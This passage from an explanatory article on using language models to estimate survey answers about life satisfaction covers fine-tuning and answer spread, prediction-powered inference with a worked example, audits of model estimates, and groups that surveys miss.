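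Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning restores the variety of people's answers. The most accurate model in Ziaei's study, trained on World Values Survey answers, kept only half of the real spread. Making its choice of answers more random changed 3.7 per cent of them and left the spread almost the same. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on enough survey answers brought four small models close to human variety on three surveys. They compared how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match with how often two people's answers do. If the model's answers match half the time and people's match a quarter of the time, the ratio is 2. Three of the four models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and all four ended near 1.

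The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to imitate real answers, while Ziaei's most accurate model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. When Ziaei tried both methods on a smaller model, imitation reduced the spread less than learning from pairs did. Skobelev and colleagues prove mathematically that variety must approach the human level as a model gets closer to the real distribution of answers. But a model that is close on its training questions can still be far off on new ones, and Ziaei tested models on questions left out of the training.

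Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model on opinion polls and reduced its average error on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. But when Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its ability to write creatively. Cao and colleagues warn that their models are suitable only for predicting survey results. Keeping a separate model for survey estimates may be safer than retraining the assistant that gives advice, but then the advice won't improve unless the assistant uses that model's estimates.

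### Asking the person

An adviser who wants to know how satisfied someone is can ask them. More training could not replace asking, because a short profile reveals little about how one person feels. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used regression to predict Lithuanian employees' answers to questions about work from 11 facts about each person, such as age, education and position. The regression did only 1.0 per cent better than a method that ignored these facts and used how often other people gave each answer.

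People's own accounts reveal far more. Ziaei cites a study in which researchers built simulated people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A chatbot can't interview every user for two hours, but it can ask how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10, how long they have felt that way and what has changed.

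A chatbot can ask a user how they feel instead of guessing, but the user's account may be skewed, and the chatbot still has to judge what would help. An official who needs a region's average can't get it by asking one person.

### Correcting an estimate with a small survey

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few real answers. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) explain the method and test it on American surveys. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to classical survey sampling.

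Suppose an official wants to know the average life satisfaction in a region. The official has profiles of 10,000 residents, listing details such as age, education and work, and has surveyed a separate random sample of 400 people.

The model predicts life satisfaction from each of the 10,000 profiles, and its predictions average 6.4. It also makes a prediction for each of the 400 people in the survey, without seeing their answers. The official subtracts each prediction from the person's actual answer and finds an average difference of −1.1, so the model is 1.1 points too high. The corrected estimate is

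6.4 + (−1.1) = 5.3

The method works even if the model is badly biased. If every prediction were two points higher, the first average would be 8.4 and the correction −3.1, and the result would still be 5.3.

The advantage over using the survey alone is a smaller standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for the predictions, 1.8 for the differences between actual and predicted answers, and 2.2 for the answers themselves. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

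√(0.8² / 10,000 + 1.8² / 400) = √(0.000064 + 0.0081) ≈ 0.09

The standard error for the survey alone is 2.2 / √400 = 0.11. To reach 0.09 without the model, the official would have to survey about 593 people instead of 400.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 people, so running the model on a million profiles would barely help. The gain depends on how much less the model's errors vary than people's answers do:

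| Method | Standard deviation of the model's errors | Standard error | Survey size with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | – | 0.110 | 400 |
| Survey and the model above | 1.8 | 0.090 | 593 |
| Survey and a weak model | 2.17 | 0.109 | 409 |
| Survey and predictions unrelated to the answers | 2.34 | 0.117 | 352 |

A weak model adds the equivalent of nine people. Predictions unrelated to the answers make the estimate less precise, because they only add noise.

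Real language models have so far performed like the weak one. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys, using census profiles of more than three million people. Statistical models trained on survey answers improved precision as much as adding 7 to 12 per cent more respondents would, but the best language models' gains were equivalent to adding less than 3 per cent. The gains were mostly even smaller for differences between groups. On the health survey, when Wei and Zhu estimated how answers varied with sex, age, education or race, the best language model's gains were equivalent to adding at most 0.7 per cent more respondents.

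Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to learn from. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 answers.

The correction matters even when it adds little precision, because it removes the model's bias. According to Ziaei, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that estimates based only on simulated answers had biases of 24 to 86 per cent.

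The correction is reliable only if the survey respondents are representative of the population and the 10,000 profiles describe that same population. Suppose contented people were more willing to take part, so that the 400 respondents were half a point more satisfied than other people with the same profiles. The average difference would then be −0.6 instead of −1.1, and the corrected estimate would be 5.8 instead of 5.3. The standard error would still be about 0.09, so the official could not detect the bias from the calculation.

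### A short audit

Before relying on a model's estimates, a user should compare them with a survey that is unlikely to be in the model's training data. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as informative as answers from 345 respondents on questions from the widely published General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 respondents on the six other survey programmes that Bang and colleagues tested. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the General Social Survey results.

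Using polls published after a model's training reduces this risk. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) went further and registered its predictions before any human answers arrived. An auditor could do the same with the next round of a national wellbeing survey.

The audit should check four things separately:

| Check | What to compare with the survey or experiment |
|---|---|
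| Level | The average prediction, noting whether it is too high or too low |
| Spread | The standard deviation, and the share of people at 4 or below |
| Group contrasts | The gap between groups such as employed and unemployed people, and its size relative to the variation within each group |
| Causes | How much the prediction changes when only one detail of a profile changes |

A single overall score can hide a serious fault in one of the measures it combines. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five measures of similarity to human answers into one score, and a second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models. The score therefore could not rank models against real respondents at that sample size, since a model can't be more human than a person.

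Spread and differences between groups need separate checks because a model can get one right and the other wrong. Powdthavee gives the example of two income groups whose life satisfaction has standard deviations of 3 and 2. A model that produces 1.5 and 1 halves the spread but correctly shows that the first group varies 1.5 times as much as the second. *When Synthetic Users Fail* describes other models that shrink the spread and exaggerate the differences between groups.

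The reasons behind a model's predictions are the hardest to check, because a model can match a survey for the wrong reason. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, correctly predicted that life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer ones. When Powdthavee removed income from 2,000 profiles, this pattern hardly changed, and changing only the income had almost no consistent effect on the spread. The model had evidently inferred the pattern from other details in the profiles. An auditor who compared only the overall results for each income group would have assumed that the model was responding to income.

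The best standard for this check is a randomised experiment, such as a trial of cash payments whose results are not yet public. An auditor without one can at least compare the model with a regression on survey data, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues did.

The audit should test the model on the task it will be used for. Li and colleagues cite Doudkin's argument that matching published percentages does not show whether a model can simulate individual respondents, because it may be estimating the population's answers directly. The audit should also try several wordings and compare the model with a simple alternative. Bang and colleagues found that using another population's real answer to the same question was as informative as surveying 10 respondents, and more informative than any of the five open models they tested. Users should repeat the audit when they switch to a new model, since newer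 releases are sometimes less accurate.

### People whom neither surveys nor the web reach

All these checks and corrections need real answers from the people in question, but some people, such as those in war zones or remote places without a telephone, rarely appear in surveys or online. Even surveys in rich countries leave people out. The American health survey that Wei and Zhu used covers only civilians living outside institutions, so it misses people in prisons and nursing homes.

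Suppose one model estimates that people in such a group average 3 on life satisfaction and another estimates 6, and both match every existing survey. No available data can show which is closer to the truth. Even if the models agreed, their estimates could still be wrong, because models can err in the same direction. When Bang and colleagues' best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

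When researchers can't survey a group, they can test a model on the most similar group they can reach and assume that its errors carry over. Hullman and colleagues argue that a model that succeeds in one setting may still make systematic errors in another. Cao and colleagues' results for African countries are encouraging, but they could test only countries that the World Values Survey had covered. A country may be hard to survey because of a war or a repressive government, which would also affect how satisfied people are.

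Arithmetic can at least limit the damage to a national average. If a survey covers 95 per cent of a country and finds an average of 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, the true national average must lie between

0.95 × 6.0 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7 and 0.95 × 6.0 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.2

even before allowing for chance and for errors in the survey itself. For the missing 5 per cent, the possible range is still the whole scale. Only interviews with some of them could narrow it, and by the formula for a standard error, a random sample of 100 would bring the chance error down to about 0.2 points if their answers varied as much as those in the worked example.
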